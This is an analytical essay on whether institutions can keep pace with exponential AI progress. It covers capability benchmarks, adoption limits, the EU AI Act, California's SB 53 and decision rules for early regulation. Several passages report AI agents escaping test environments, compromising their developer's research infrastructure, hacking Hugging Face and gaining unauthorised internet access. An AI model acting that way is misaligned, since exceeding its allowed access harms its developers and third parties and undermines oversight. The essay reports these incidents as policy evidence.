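Part of the gap arises because automatic scoring doesn't check everything that matters in real work. METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet real issues from software projects, and the agent's code passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its attempts by hand and found none that a project could have accepted without changes. The model is long out of date, but developers still train AI mostly on problems that a computer can check.

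METR's November evaluation therefore included tasks without an automatic test. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year ago were "clearly below" it. The two findings may be compatible, since a design can meet a minimum standard without being useful to researchers. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Nobody can yet give a doubling time for judgment, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

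Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists known for their scepticism about explosive AI progress, ran a more demanding test with colleagues, described in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). They asked researchers who had written two unpublished AI papers to write down the papers' main research questions. AI agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. Those researchers reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both.

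The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written what they were reading and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge both problems. A reader also commented that the test measured the model together with the software that managed its time and budget. Better software might fix some of these failures without a better model.

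Results on paid freelance work look very different. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and measures how often the agent's work is judged at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

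That is a 16-fold rise in about a year, faster than the growth in METR's horizon, on projects where people judge the quality. The score can't keep doubling, because two more doublings would take it past 100%. The rise is strong evidence against the idea that AI improves only where a computer can mark the answer. But a freelance project comes with a brief, and somebody has already decided that it is worth doing. The agents in Kapoor and Narayanan's test failed largely at deciding what was worth pursuing. Together, these results suggest that well-specified professional work is becoming automatable much faster than the choice of what to work on.

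### How adoption limits the pace

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing better methods from building useful products and from adoption, and argue that adoption sets the pace of economic change. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and the way people worked. On this view, even a model that doubles its score in a few months will spread only as fast as organisations change, and organisations should adopt it more slowly where mistakes would be more dangerous.

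Their latest essay applies similar reasoning to AI research, using Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI makes a share f of a process s times faster and the rest stays as slow as before, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share of the process that AI speeds up | AI part 10 times faster | AI part 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times |
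| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times |

If half of a project's time goes to meetings, permits and physical tests, AI may speed up only the other half. Once AI does that half quickly, making it ten times faster barely shortens the project. In general, if AI can speed up only a fraction f of the original time, the overall speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − f), however fast AI becomes. AI's effects on the world can therefore follow an S-curve even if its capability does not.

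However, Amdahl's law protects institutions only while f, the share of the work that AI can't do, stays constant. If improvements in AI keep halving f, the limit on the overall speedup keeps doubling, and the consequences grow exponentially too. Kapoor and Narayanan leave open how many bottlenecks will remain, and write that the answer could "dramatically impact" estimates of the pace of progress. They add that their own study identifies just one unresolved bottleneck, which may not be essential to automating AI research.

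Unreliable AI can still be worth using, because a user can try the AI first and pay a person if it fails. If a person would charge H, and it costs a to run the AI and c to check its work, trying the AI first saves money on average when its success rate p satisfies

p > (a + c)/H

Suppose a client tries AI first and hires a person if it fails. At a success rate of 2.5%, this saves money only if running the AI and checking its work costs less than a fortieth of the person's fee, but at 41.3% it can cost up to about two-fifths. A year's progress on the Remote Labor Index could therefore make AI a sensible first choice for many clients, and adoption could rise quite suddenly. Where checking costs almost as much as doing the work, as it may in a complicated legal case, the AI must succeed almost every time to save money.

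Adoption inside AI companies has been extremely fast. The median OpenAI researcher used just over $600 of AI a day in mid-August, at customer prices. EconoTimes reports that the figure had reached $2,400 by October, though part of the increase may reflect a shift to more expensive models. Researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. OpenAI is about as favourable a setting as exists, with expert users, no outside approval to wait for and a direct interest in the product, so adoption will take longer in places like hospitals and tax offices.

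Even at OpenAI, progress has not sped up as much as AI use has grown. According to the September report, researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had more compute. The report also predicted that the tasks AI can't do will become the main bottlenecks. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output. This fits Naam's earlier argument that AI research needs more than extra AI researchers. It gives less support to the idea that slow adoption will hold back the feedback loop, because the companies that need to adopt AI for that loop are the ones that make it.

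### Consequences that need no broad adoption

Some effects of AI require only one capable user. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before sites could be repaired. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites.

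A handful of researchers had found something that affected most of the web, whether or not website owners used AI or had even heard of the models involved. Adoption mattered only for the defence, since a published fix protects a site only once its owner installs it.

Searching for software flaws also doesn't require a reliable AI. If an agent has a 1% chance of finding a flaw on each attempt and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 460 give 99%. A test can usually confirm whether a suspected flaw is real, so failed attempts use little more than computing time. Repeated attempts on one program are not fully independent, because a model may miss the same flaw every time, but an attacker who doesn't care which program they break into can try thousands of others.

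How capable the same agents seem therefore depends on the success rate a person needs. On the October curve for OpenAI's internal work, the 80% horizon is 16 minutes, but the 5% horizon is about 190 hours, or nearly five working weeks. The 5% figure extends the curve far beyond the eight-hour tasks in the data, so the exact number is unreliable. The gap still shows that Naam's 80% standard, which suits an employer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, would badly underestimate what an attacker willing to make many attempts could get from it.

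SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported that by October 26 attackers had used the PHP flaws to break into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks. To do widespread harm, an attacker who finds a flaw still has to exploit it on many servers before the owners react. In this case, defenders found the flaws first and had fixes ready, but one episode can't establish how often that will happen.

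AI developers can also cause harm before they release a model. On July 20, OpenAI discovered that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and temporarily shut down a service it used for training. EconoTimes reports that California has since sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which, according to the state, its agents escaped from test environments. If agents can do this during development, slow public adoption gives no protection against it.

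### Which consequences keep pace

How closely a consequence follows the exponential depends mainly on how reliable the AI must be, how cheaply somebody can check its work, and how many people have to change what they do:

| Consequence | Reliability needed | Who has to adopt AI | Likely delay behind benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | Low, because a test can confirm each find | One person or team | Little or none |
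| Faster AI research | Moderate, with people choosing the direction | A few eager companies | Short, but limited by chips and judgment |
| Automation of freelance projects | Good enough to satisfy the client | Many separate buyers | Probably a few years |
| Unsupervised work in hospitals or courts | Very high | Whole institutions and their regulators | Many years |

The delays are rough judgments, and the third is the least certain. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose so fast that cost may soon stop deterring clients, but we can't tell from scores on past projects how quickly clients will change their habits. Naam's evidence is most relevant to the last row. If 80% reliability on real work has barely improved since March, the much higher reliability that a hospital needs could take a long time to reach, even while METR's horizon doubles several more times.

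Naam's gap is much less reassuring about misuse. Someone looking for one exploitable flaw can discard failed attempts, so a 1% success rate may be enough, though no employer would accept it. AI's effects on employment and productivity are easier for a legislature to see, but they depend on reliability and broad adoption and will tend to come later. If lawmakers wait for those effects as their first clear sign, the time adoption takes will add to their own delay in responding.

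## How fast institutions respond

Lawmakers have to notice a problem, agree on what to do, turn the agreement into law and then get people to comply. Institutional lag is the sum of these four stages, and the length of each depends on different things:

| Stage | What sets its length |
|---|---|
| Noticing | How visible the harm is, and who holds the evidence |
| Agreeing | How many people can block a decision, and what they stand to lose |
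| Enacting | Formal procedure, such as readings, votes and elections |
| Enforcing | Technical standards, staff, budgets, and the time companies get to comply |

Institutions are slow to notice advances in AI because a few companies hold most of the evidence. Amodei writes that for years AI seemed about as important as the latest consumer app to anyone who judged it by what it could already do, so few policymakers would act on a forecast. In June he worried that the steps governments had begun to take were at least a year behind the technology.

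### The pacing problem

Legal scholars call this mismatch the pacing problem. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), a collection of essays, was an early book-length treatment. In it, the law professor Gary Marchant compared the exponential growth of computing power and biological knowledge with evidence that legislatures, regulators and courts had become slower in recent decades. As the writer Larry Downes put it, "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem*, 2018).

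Besides criticizing slowness, Marchant argues that legislators write laws as if conditions will not change. The US Congress, for example, tied its requirements for cleaning up polluted air to a particular ozone standard. The same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically, but Congress made no allowance for a new one, and passing the law faster would not have fixed that.

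Andrew Askland's introduction to the collection explains why law tends to follow technology. Lawmakers have to choose principles that suit the facts, so they need the facts first. Askland thinks that if they ignored a technology until it was nearly ready for the public, they would have to learn everything at once, after engineers and investors had settled on a design that is hard to change. Waiting is also risky with AI, since OpenAI's agents caused trouble while the company was still developing them.

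Passing laws faster would not remove two other obstacles that Marchant describes in a later paper, *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. He writes that many of AI's risks, including mass unemployment and biased algorithms, belong to no existing agency, and that governments hesitate to hold back an industry in which they compete with other countries.

### Seven years of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt so far to regulate the technology. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide last updated in October 2026, gives most of its timetable:

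| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law |
| August 2024 | The law enters into force |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain practices apply |
| August 2025 | Duties apply to providers of general-purpose models, without fines |
| August 2026 | Enforcement begins, including fines for those providers |
| December 2027 | Rules apply to stand-alone high-risk systems (originally August 2026) |
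| August 2028 | Rules apply to high-risk systems built into products (originally August 2027) |

The EU took 39 months to make the AI Act and is taking another 48 to put all of it into effect. Complaints about slow legislatures are usually about the first period.

The EU AI Act took 39 months to go from proposal to law, and legislators used some of that time to update it. The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses. ChatGPT appeared while the Parliament and member states were negotiating, and the final law had a new chapter on general-purpose models like the one behind it. From ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the EU needed 20 months to get those rules into law and 44 months to be able to fine anyone for breaking them.

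The later delay happened largely because technical standards weren't ready. These standards tell companies in detail how to comply, and a company that follows an official one is presumed to be obeying the law. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies to produce standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and the next one. By October 2026 they had published one standard, and the rest were still in development.

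So the EU quickly passed another law to postpone the high-risk rules. The Commission proposed this "Digital Omnibus" on November 19, 2025, and it entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The process took just over eight months and ended six days before the rules would have applied. The Council of the EU's press release *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says negotiators gave the postponement "utmost priority" because of the deadline. That fixed deadline was about to affect thousands of companies, and moving it required no technical knowledge.

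The same law bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, from December 2026. Critics doubt that the postponement achieved much. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has delayed the requirements without fixing this. If she is right, the EU's problem is the content of its rules as much as their timing.

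The EU's AI Office can now demand documents, test models and order companies to reduce risks. It can also fine a model provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For OpenAI, with revenue of over $40 billion a year, 3% would be more than $1.2 billion. National authorities enforce much of the rest of the AI Act, and the European Commission acknowledges in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that successful enforcement depends on member states giving them enough resources.

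### California and Washington

California moved faster, with a narrower law. In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which at first would have made developers test their most powerful models for dangerous capabilities before release. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* describes the heavy opposition from industry groups. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In January 2025, Wiener introduced SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). That was a year after Wiener introduced SB 53 and almost two years after he introduced SB 1047.

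Wiener made concessions to get the bill passed quickly. A California Assembly committee analysis lists several, including dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million. He also gave up a provision that would have let the state's Attorney General update the definition of a covered developer. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the Department of Technology instead recommends changes to key definitions, which take effect only if the Legislature adopts them. Every update therefore has to go through the agreeing and enacting stages again.

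SB 53 needed an update within a year. The Legislature meant it to cover leading models, so it applies to those trained with more than 10^26 operations, but better methods have let developers build leading models with fewer. Kaplan has since written that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than that amount, though his figures may not match the statute's definition exactly because it also counts later fine-tuning.

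SB 53's reporting rules also had a gap. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, the state decided that the incident fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, losing control of a model is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury. Wiener says Newsom should have signed the stricter bill.

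This was a serious failure for a law whose main purpose was to help the state notice problems. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to avoid legislating too early or too late, because disclosure is supposed to supply the evidence for better laws later. The public learned of the hack anyway, and California reacted within months. On November 18, its Government Operations Agency recommended mandatory standards, independent testing, and powers to order emergency shutdowns and cap recursive self-improvement, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These are still recommendations, and most would need new legislation.

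New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency and incident reporting for the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress has passed no comparable federal law. Presidents have partly filled the gap with executive orders, which are quick to issue because nobody else has to agree to them. A later president can revoke them just as quickly. Joe Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report safety tests to the government, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Trump has since issued his own order, which Amodei regards as an incremental step towards a larger government role.

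Congress can act on AI when the harm is familiar. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It was introduced in June 2024, and Trump signed it 11 months later. Victims could testify in person, and almost nobody wanted to defend the practice.

In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) described strong AI legislation as much more likely after the election, though Trump would still have to sign it. If the new Congress introduced a bill in January 2027 and moved as fast as California did with SB 53, the rules would take effect in January 2028. Most of the dates Lifland and colleagues give for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher fall before then.

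### Thirteen years of talks

International agreements are even slower. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2013, and on November 21, 2026, they agreed to start drafting rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

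In this case governments noticed the problem years before such weapons were common, but the early start didn't help much. Starting early shortens the lag only if governments eventually reach an agreement, and a single government can block a decision because the talks run by consensus.

Britain wants to try a different forum, the G20 group of large economies. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Principles are easier to agree on than a treaty, but Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports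 that Burnham wants them settled before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. Parliament could pass such a bill on its own, but under this plan the bill would wait for an agreement that needs the United States, China and Russia.

### Responses that took days or weeks

The same kinds of institution can also act very quickly. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008. The House of Representatives rejected a first bill to rescue the financial system on September 29, and the Dow Jones share index fell 7% that day. On October 3, 18 days after the bankruptcy filing, the House passed a revised bill that provided up to $700 billion, and President George W. Bush signed it into law.

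In 2020, Congress passed a relief package of about $2.2 trillion 16 days after the World Health Organization described Covid-19 as a pandemic. The Senate vote was 96 to 0.

Congress could act this quickly partly because the damage was already visible and new figures arrived daily. Almost every member had voters who were losing money, so blocking the bill was riskier than passing it. The main remedy was money, which the government already knew how to distribute. New rules for banks took much longer. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act 22 months after Lehman's collapse, and banks had until 2015 to comply with its best-known restriction, on trading with their own money. Since AI safety laws mostly consist of new rules, Dodd-Frank is the better guide to how long they would take after a disaster.

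Regulators can skip the agreeing and enacting stages when they already have the power they need. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026 and had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI by mid-October, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC used the authority over unfair and deceptive business practices that Congress gave it in 1938. However, a subpoena only obtains information, and any penalty or change in the companies' practices would take longer.

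Companies respond fastest because a few executives can decide. OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning on August 18, 2026. From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a central system can now stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. But OpenAI also decided when to resume, and its pause did not bind its competitors.

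Warnings about AI meet some of these conditions. The escaped agents were visible, somebody was in charge of them, and switching them off was an obvious remedy. This is consistent with the speed of the reaction in California, at the FTC and inside OpenAI. A warning that the next model could help an amateur make a biological weapon meets hardly any of the conditions. Nobody has been hurt, the tests are open to dispute, and the companies that would bear the cost of a rule can lobby against it, while the people it would protect don't know who they are. If such a threat became as visible as Lehman's bankruptcy, the damage might already be irreversible.

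### How many doublings fit into a law

HKS Student Review's *Wrangling with Explosive AI Growth* recommends METR's seven-month doubling time to policymakers as a concrete way to track AI. The AI Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force, which is 5.6 doublings at that pace, or about 48-fold growth in the time horizon. At the 3.6 months that METR measured on its newest tasks, another law that took as long would span 10.8 doublings, or about 1,800-fold growth. Other processes compare as follows:

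| Process | Duration | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank rescue, 2008 | 18 days | 1.06 times | 1.1 times |
| The EU's Digital Omnibus | 8 months | 2.2 times | 4.7 times |
| SB 53, introduction to effect | 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| AI Act, proposal to entry into force | 39 months | 48 times | 1,800 times |
| AI Act, proposal to fines for model providers | 63 months | 500 times | 185,000 times |

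To fit a new AI Act into 5.6 doublings at the faster pace, the EU would have to pass it in 20 months.

The HKS essay is optimistic about such numbers, noting that policymakers made sense of industrial growth by inventing standard time, the metric system and national income statistics. These inventions helped, but they took a long time. American railways adopted standard time in 1883, and governments began to publish national income figures regularly only in the 1930s, well over a century after the first factories.

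The numbers in the table are also a poor measure of failure. In the 16 days before Congress passed its Covid relief package, confirmed US cases rose from a little over 1,000 to about 100,000, partly because of more testing. That is more than six doublings, compared with 5.6 for the AI Act. Nobody calls the package late for that reason, because it was mainly meant to keep households and businesses solvent, and it arrived before most of them had run out of money.

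### Whether the threshold falls inside the lag

The time available to an institution is the time AI takes to reach the critical threshold. As with a ceiling, that is the number of doublings left multiplied by the doubling time. Suppose the best system can do a 40-hour working week, as GPT-6 Astra can, and that a particular danger begins at one of three longer horizons:

| Threshold | Doublings away | Time available at 7 months per doubling | At 3.6 months |
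|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (160 hours) | 2 | 14 months | 7 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 40 months | 20 months |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 9 | 63 months | 32 months |

A law that takes 39 months would arrive after AI reaches the one-month threshold at either pace. At the slower pace, it would arrive just before the one-year threshold and two years before the ten-year threshold. At the faster pace, it would arrive 19 months after the one-year threshold and seven months after the ten-year threshold. A law that takes 12 months, as SB 53 did, would be late only for the one-month threshold, and only at the faster pace. So 1,800-fold growth is harmless if the threshold is 10,000 times today's level but disastrous if it is only twice today's level. The weakest part of the claim that AI has already outpaced institutions is that nobody knows where most of these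 thresholds are.

A late rule can still be partly effective. A rule on hiring software that arrives two years late will have come too late for some job applicants, but it can still protect later ones. Askland's concern about settled designs applies here, since each year of delay makes the software more expensive to change. A late rule may be useless against a biological weapon that has already been released or a model whose weights thieves have copied.

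A legislature can also write its rules before the systems exist. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law review article, argues that rushing to govern new technology may cause the law to lose its most valuable qualities, durability and generality. Negligence law didn't need rewriting for each new machine, and the FTC could investigate AI companies under a power older than the electronic computer. This is a strong argument for leaving the law alone where courts can make a company pay for the harm it has done, but it is much weaker where the harm is too large for any company to pay for.

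The AI Act's rules are fairly general. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control. The European Commission says these duties extend to risks that have only recently drawn public attention, such as AI acting outside human control. On that reading, a law finalized in 2024 covers the kind of escape that SB 53's reporting rules missed. But the Commission has an incentive to read its own powers broadly, and companies may challenge that interpretation in court.

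The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses argued in 2007 that techniques for writing technology-neutral laws may treat existing technologies fairly but don't work when technology keeps changing. She would rely instead on institutions that keep adjusting the law. The AI Act supports her argument. A general rule saves lawmakers time by leaving more of the work to the people who enforce it. "Address the risk of losing control" applies to any future model, but somebody still has to decide what counts as enough for each one. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested official standards for general-purpose models and was relying on a code of practice.

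### Whether AI could speed institutions up

If AI can do months of skilled work in hours, governments could use it too. Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how much this would help. Suppose half of the 39 months that the EU spent on the AI Act went on research, drafting, translation and legal checks, and AI makes that work ten times faster. The Act would then take 21 months. This is a large gain, but it would only roughly offset a fall in the doubling time from seven months to 3.6. If such work made up only a quarter of the 39 months, the Act would still take 30 months. Even infinitely fast AI would only reduce that to 29, because AI can't shorten the hours that politicians spend bargaining or bring an election forward.

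AI looks more promising for noticing problems and enforcing rules. It could search incident reports for patterns, test each new model as soon as regulators get access to it, and draft the technical standards that Europe's committees failed to deliver. Committee members would still have to settle their disagreements, but they could work from a complete draft.

Amodei makes a similar case for medicines. A drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through US or European regulation, and he thinks AI simulation could soon replace some of the slow experiments. He wants agencies to decide now what evidence they would need to accept such methods, so that they can switch as soon as the methods work. He also expects AI to produce enough new drug candidates to overload the present system. AI regulators could be overloaded too, because companies, lobbyists and members of the public can all use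 AI to write more and longer submissions. Reading these would use up some of the speed that officials gain.

Public bodies also can't adopt AI as freely as its makers do. *AI's great divergence* (Basu, 2026) reports that Claude led fewer than 1% of Anthropic's AI research tasks in February 2026 and more than a quarter by August, with people supervising. A regulator that handed over a quarter of its decisions in six months would have to defend them in court, and it would probably be using a model made by one of the companies it regulates. OpenAI acknowledged in November that it still can't fully rely on AI to behave as intended. Until regulators can fully rely on it, they will have to check its work themselves, which limits how much time they save.

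## Deciding what to do when the end date is unknown

A government that can't legislate much faster can still choose when to start, but it has to choose without knowing when growth will end. If it prepares for growth that then stops, it will have hired inspectors and imposed delays and rules that nobody needed. If it waits while growth continues, it may face harm that earlier action would have prevented. One of these errors can be far worse than the other, so a government can have good reason to prepare for continued growth even if that growth is unlikely.

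### A break-even rule

Let p be the chance that AI crosses a critical threshold before a later response would work. H is the harm that would follow, e is the share of it that early action would prevent, and C is the cost of acting early. Waiting then costs p·H on average, while acting costs C + p·(1 − e)·H. Acting now is cheaper if

p·e·H > C

which is the same as p > C/(e·H). Suppose that crossing the threshold would cause $1 trillion of harm. All the numbers in this table are invented:

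| Policy | Cost | Harm prevented | Break-even p | Net gain at p = 2% | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rules | $0.2 billion | 2% | 1% | $0.2 billion | $1.8 billion | $9.8 billion |
| Mandatory testing | $10 billion | 20% | 5% | −$6 billion | $10 billion | $90 billion |
| A year's slowdown | $200 billion | 50% | 40% | −$190 billion | −$150 billion | $50 billion |

Someone who puts p at 10% and someone who puts it at 50% disagree strongly about AI, but on these numbers both should support mandatory testing. But the rule only compares each policy with doing nothing. At 50%, the slowdown also beats doing nothing, but testing gains more. The slowdown becomes the better choice only when p is above 63%.

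Here p is the chance that AI crosses the threshold during the lag, not the chance that growth continues. Gott's rule gives a trend that began in 2019 a 70% chance of outlasting a three-year lag. If AI has a one-in-five chance of crossing the threshold in those three years when growth continues throughout, p is about 14%, plus the chance that AI crosses the threshold and then stops improving before the lag ends.

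The rule is least helpful for the worst outcomes. If H is $100 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the slowdown breaks even when p is 0.4%. The decision then depends on whether p is 0.1% or 1%, and nobody has data that could settle that.

### What a plateau would change

The argument that AI progress can't go on forever is a reason to lower p only if growth is likely to stop below the threshold or slow down well before reaching it. A plateau well above the threshold would hardly delay when AI crosses it.

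AI also keeps its existing capabilities after a plateau. A model that can find flaws in banking software can still find them after progress stops, and more people may be able to afford it because prices can keep falling. No one can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights (the learned numbers that make it work).

A plateau in AI capability would help the law keep up more than people who warn that AI will outrun it tend to recognize. Once capability stops multiplying, a law drafted for today's systems still fits them when it takes effect, so a 39-month legislative process delays the law without making it obsolete. Because the law would still arrive late, it would help most with harms that build up over years and much less with harm done by a single event.

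### The Collingridge dilemma

The break-even rule also doesn't account for the risk that early rules will aim at the wrong target. But waiting for better knowledge makes a technology harder to control, because by then whole industries depend on it. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He advised favouring decisions that are easy to reverse, because forecasts of a technology's effects are so often wrong.

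Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a law written today would prevent 5% of the harm, while a well-informed law written later would prevent 40%. Waiting is better as long as the later law has more than a one-in-eight chance of arriving in time. Exponential growth makes that chance smaller. If clear evidence of a danger appears three doublings before the threshold, legislators have 21 months to respond when the doubling time is seven months, but about 11 months when it is 3.6 months. California moved quickly on SB 53 and still needed 12 months.

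### Transparency first, then binding tests

Anthropic first responded to the dilemma by supporting transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. Amodei writes that the aim was to give legislators evidence for more precise rules later. By June 2026 he thought that evidence was available. In his view, Claude Mythos Preview had shown that leading models endanger cybersecurity, and he expected biological risks to follow, perhaps soon. He now wanted a regulator similar to the US Federal Aviation Administration that would require tests and could block models that failed them.

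The rules proposed in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report every six months and give an independent evaluator access to their best models. A government agency could fine them, stop further releases and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, the law could require the agency to go to court first.

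The framework's compute threshold is a tenth of that in California's SB 53, so it would cover many of the efficient models that SB 53 doesn't. But it keeps SB 53's narrow definition of a reportable loss of control, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face hack either, unless the agents' behaviour fell under a separate clause about models that deceive their developer.

The biggest practical problem is that hardly anyone is ready to do the testing. Anthropic concedes that there is no mature system of independent evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raises the same problem with a rival proposal from OpenAI, under which evaluators could not block a release. Policymakers would still have to define the thresholds and build the institutions that assess models. Until there is an agreed pass mark, officials would decide at their own discretion whether to block a model.

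The US government already uses such discretion. On June 12, the day after Amodei published his essay, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), the company couldn't separate users by nationality and had to disable both models for everyone. The advocacy group ARI (2026) writes that by August the administration was "regularly preventing" releases of leading models on "unspecified criteria". This weakens the objection that a testing law would give the state a dangerous new power, since the state is already blocking models and a good law would add criteria and a right of appeal.

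Legislators might not pass one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. A strategy that starts with transparency requirements could easily fail to produce anything stricter.

### Whose interests the proposals serve

Fudan University makes the fullest case that Anthropic's proposals benefit Anthropic. It argues that the company already pays for extensive safety testing, so requiring such testing by law would cost it little while burdening startups, universities and open-source developers. It also argues that talking about catastrophic risk advertised Anthropic's expertise to investors before the company went public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when it asked everyone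 to slow down. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but warns against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

The claim about startups and universities is weak, because the revenue and spending thresholds would exempt nearly all of them. Large companies that publish their models' weights have more reason to worry because, unlike Anthropic, they could not comply with an order to restrict a model that others have already downloaded. Slowing the whole industry would also tend to preserve the leader's advantage.

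Some of Amodei's positions don't fit the charge. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress, and he says obeying AI regulations should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points but calls even Anthropic's best safety practices "woefully inadequate", and thinks the company's race to stay ahead pushes its rivals to race as well.

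Anthropic's interests are a good reason for somebody else to estimate the danger and set the thresholds, though they don't show that Anthropic's own estimates are wrong.

### Rules triggered by measured capability

A legislature can avoid betting on a date by writing a rule that takes effect only when AI reaches a measured level. If growth stops first, the rule never applies and costs little. Suppose the one-year slowdown in the table became a standby rule that costs $1 billion to prepare and another $200 billion if triggered. With a perfect trigger, the break-even p falls from 40% to 0.3%. If the trigger also goes off in a fifth of the cases where AI would never have reached the threshold, the break-even p rises to 12%, still far below 40%.

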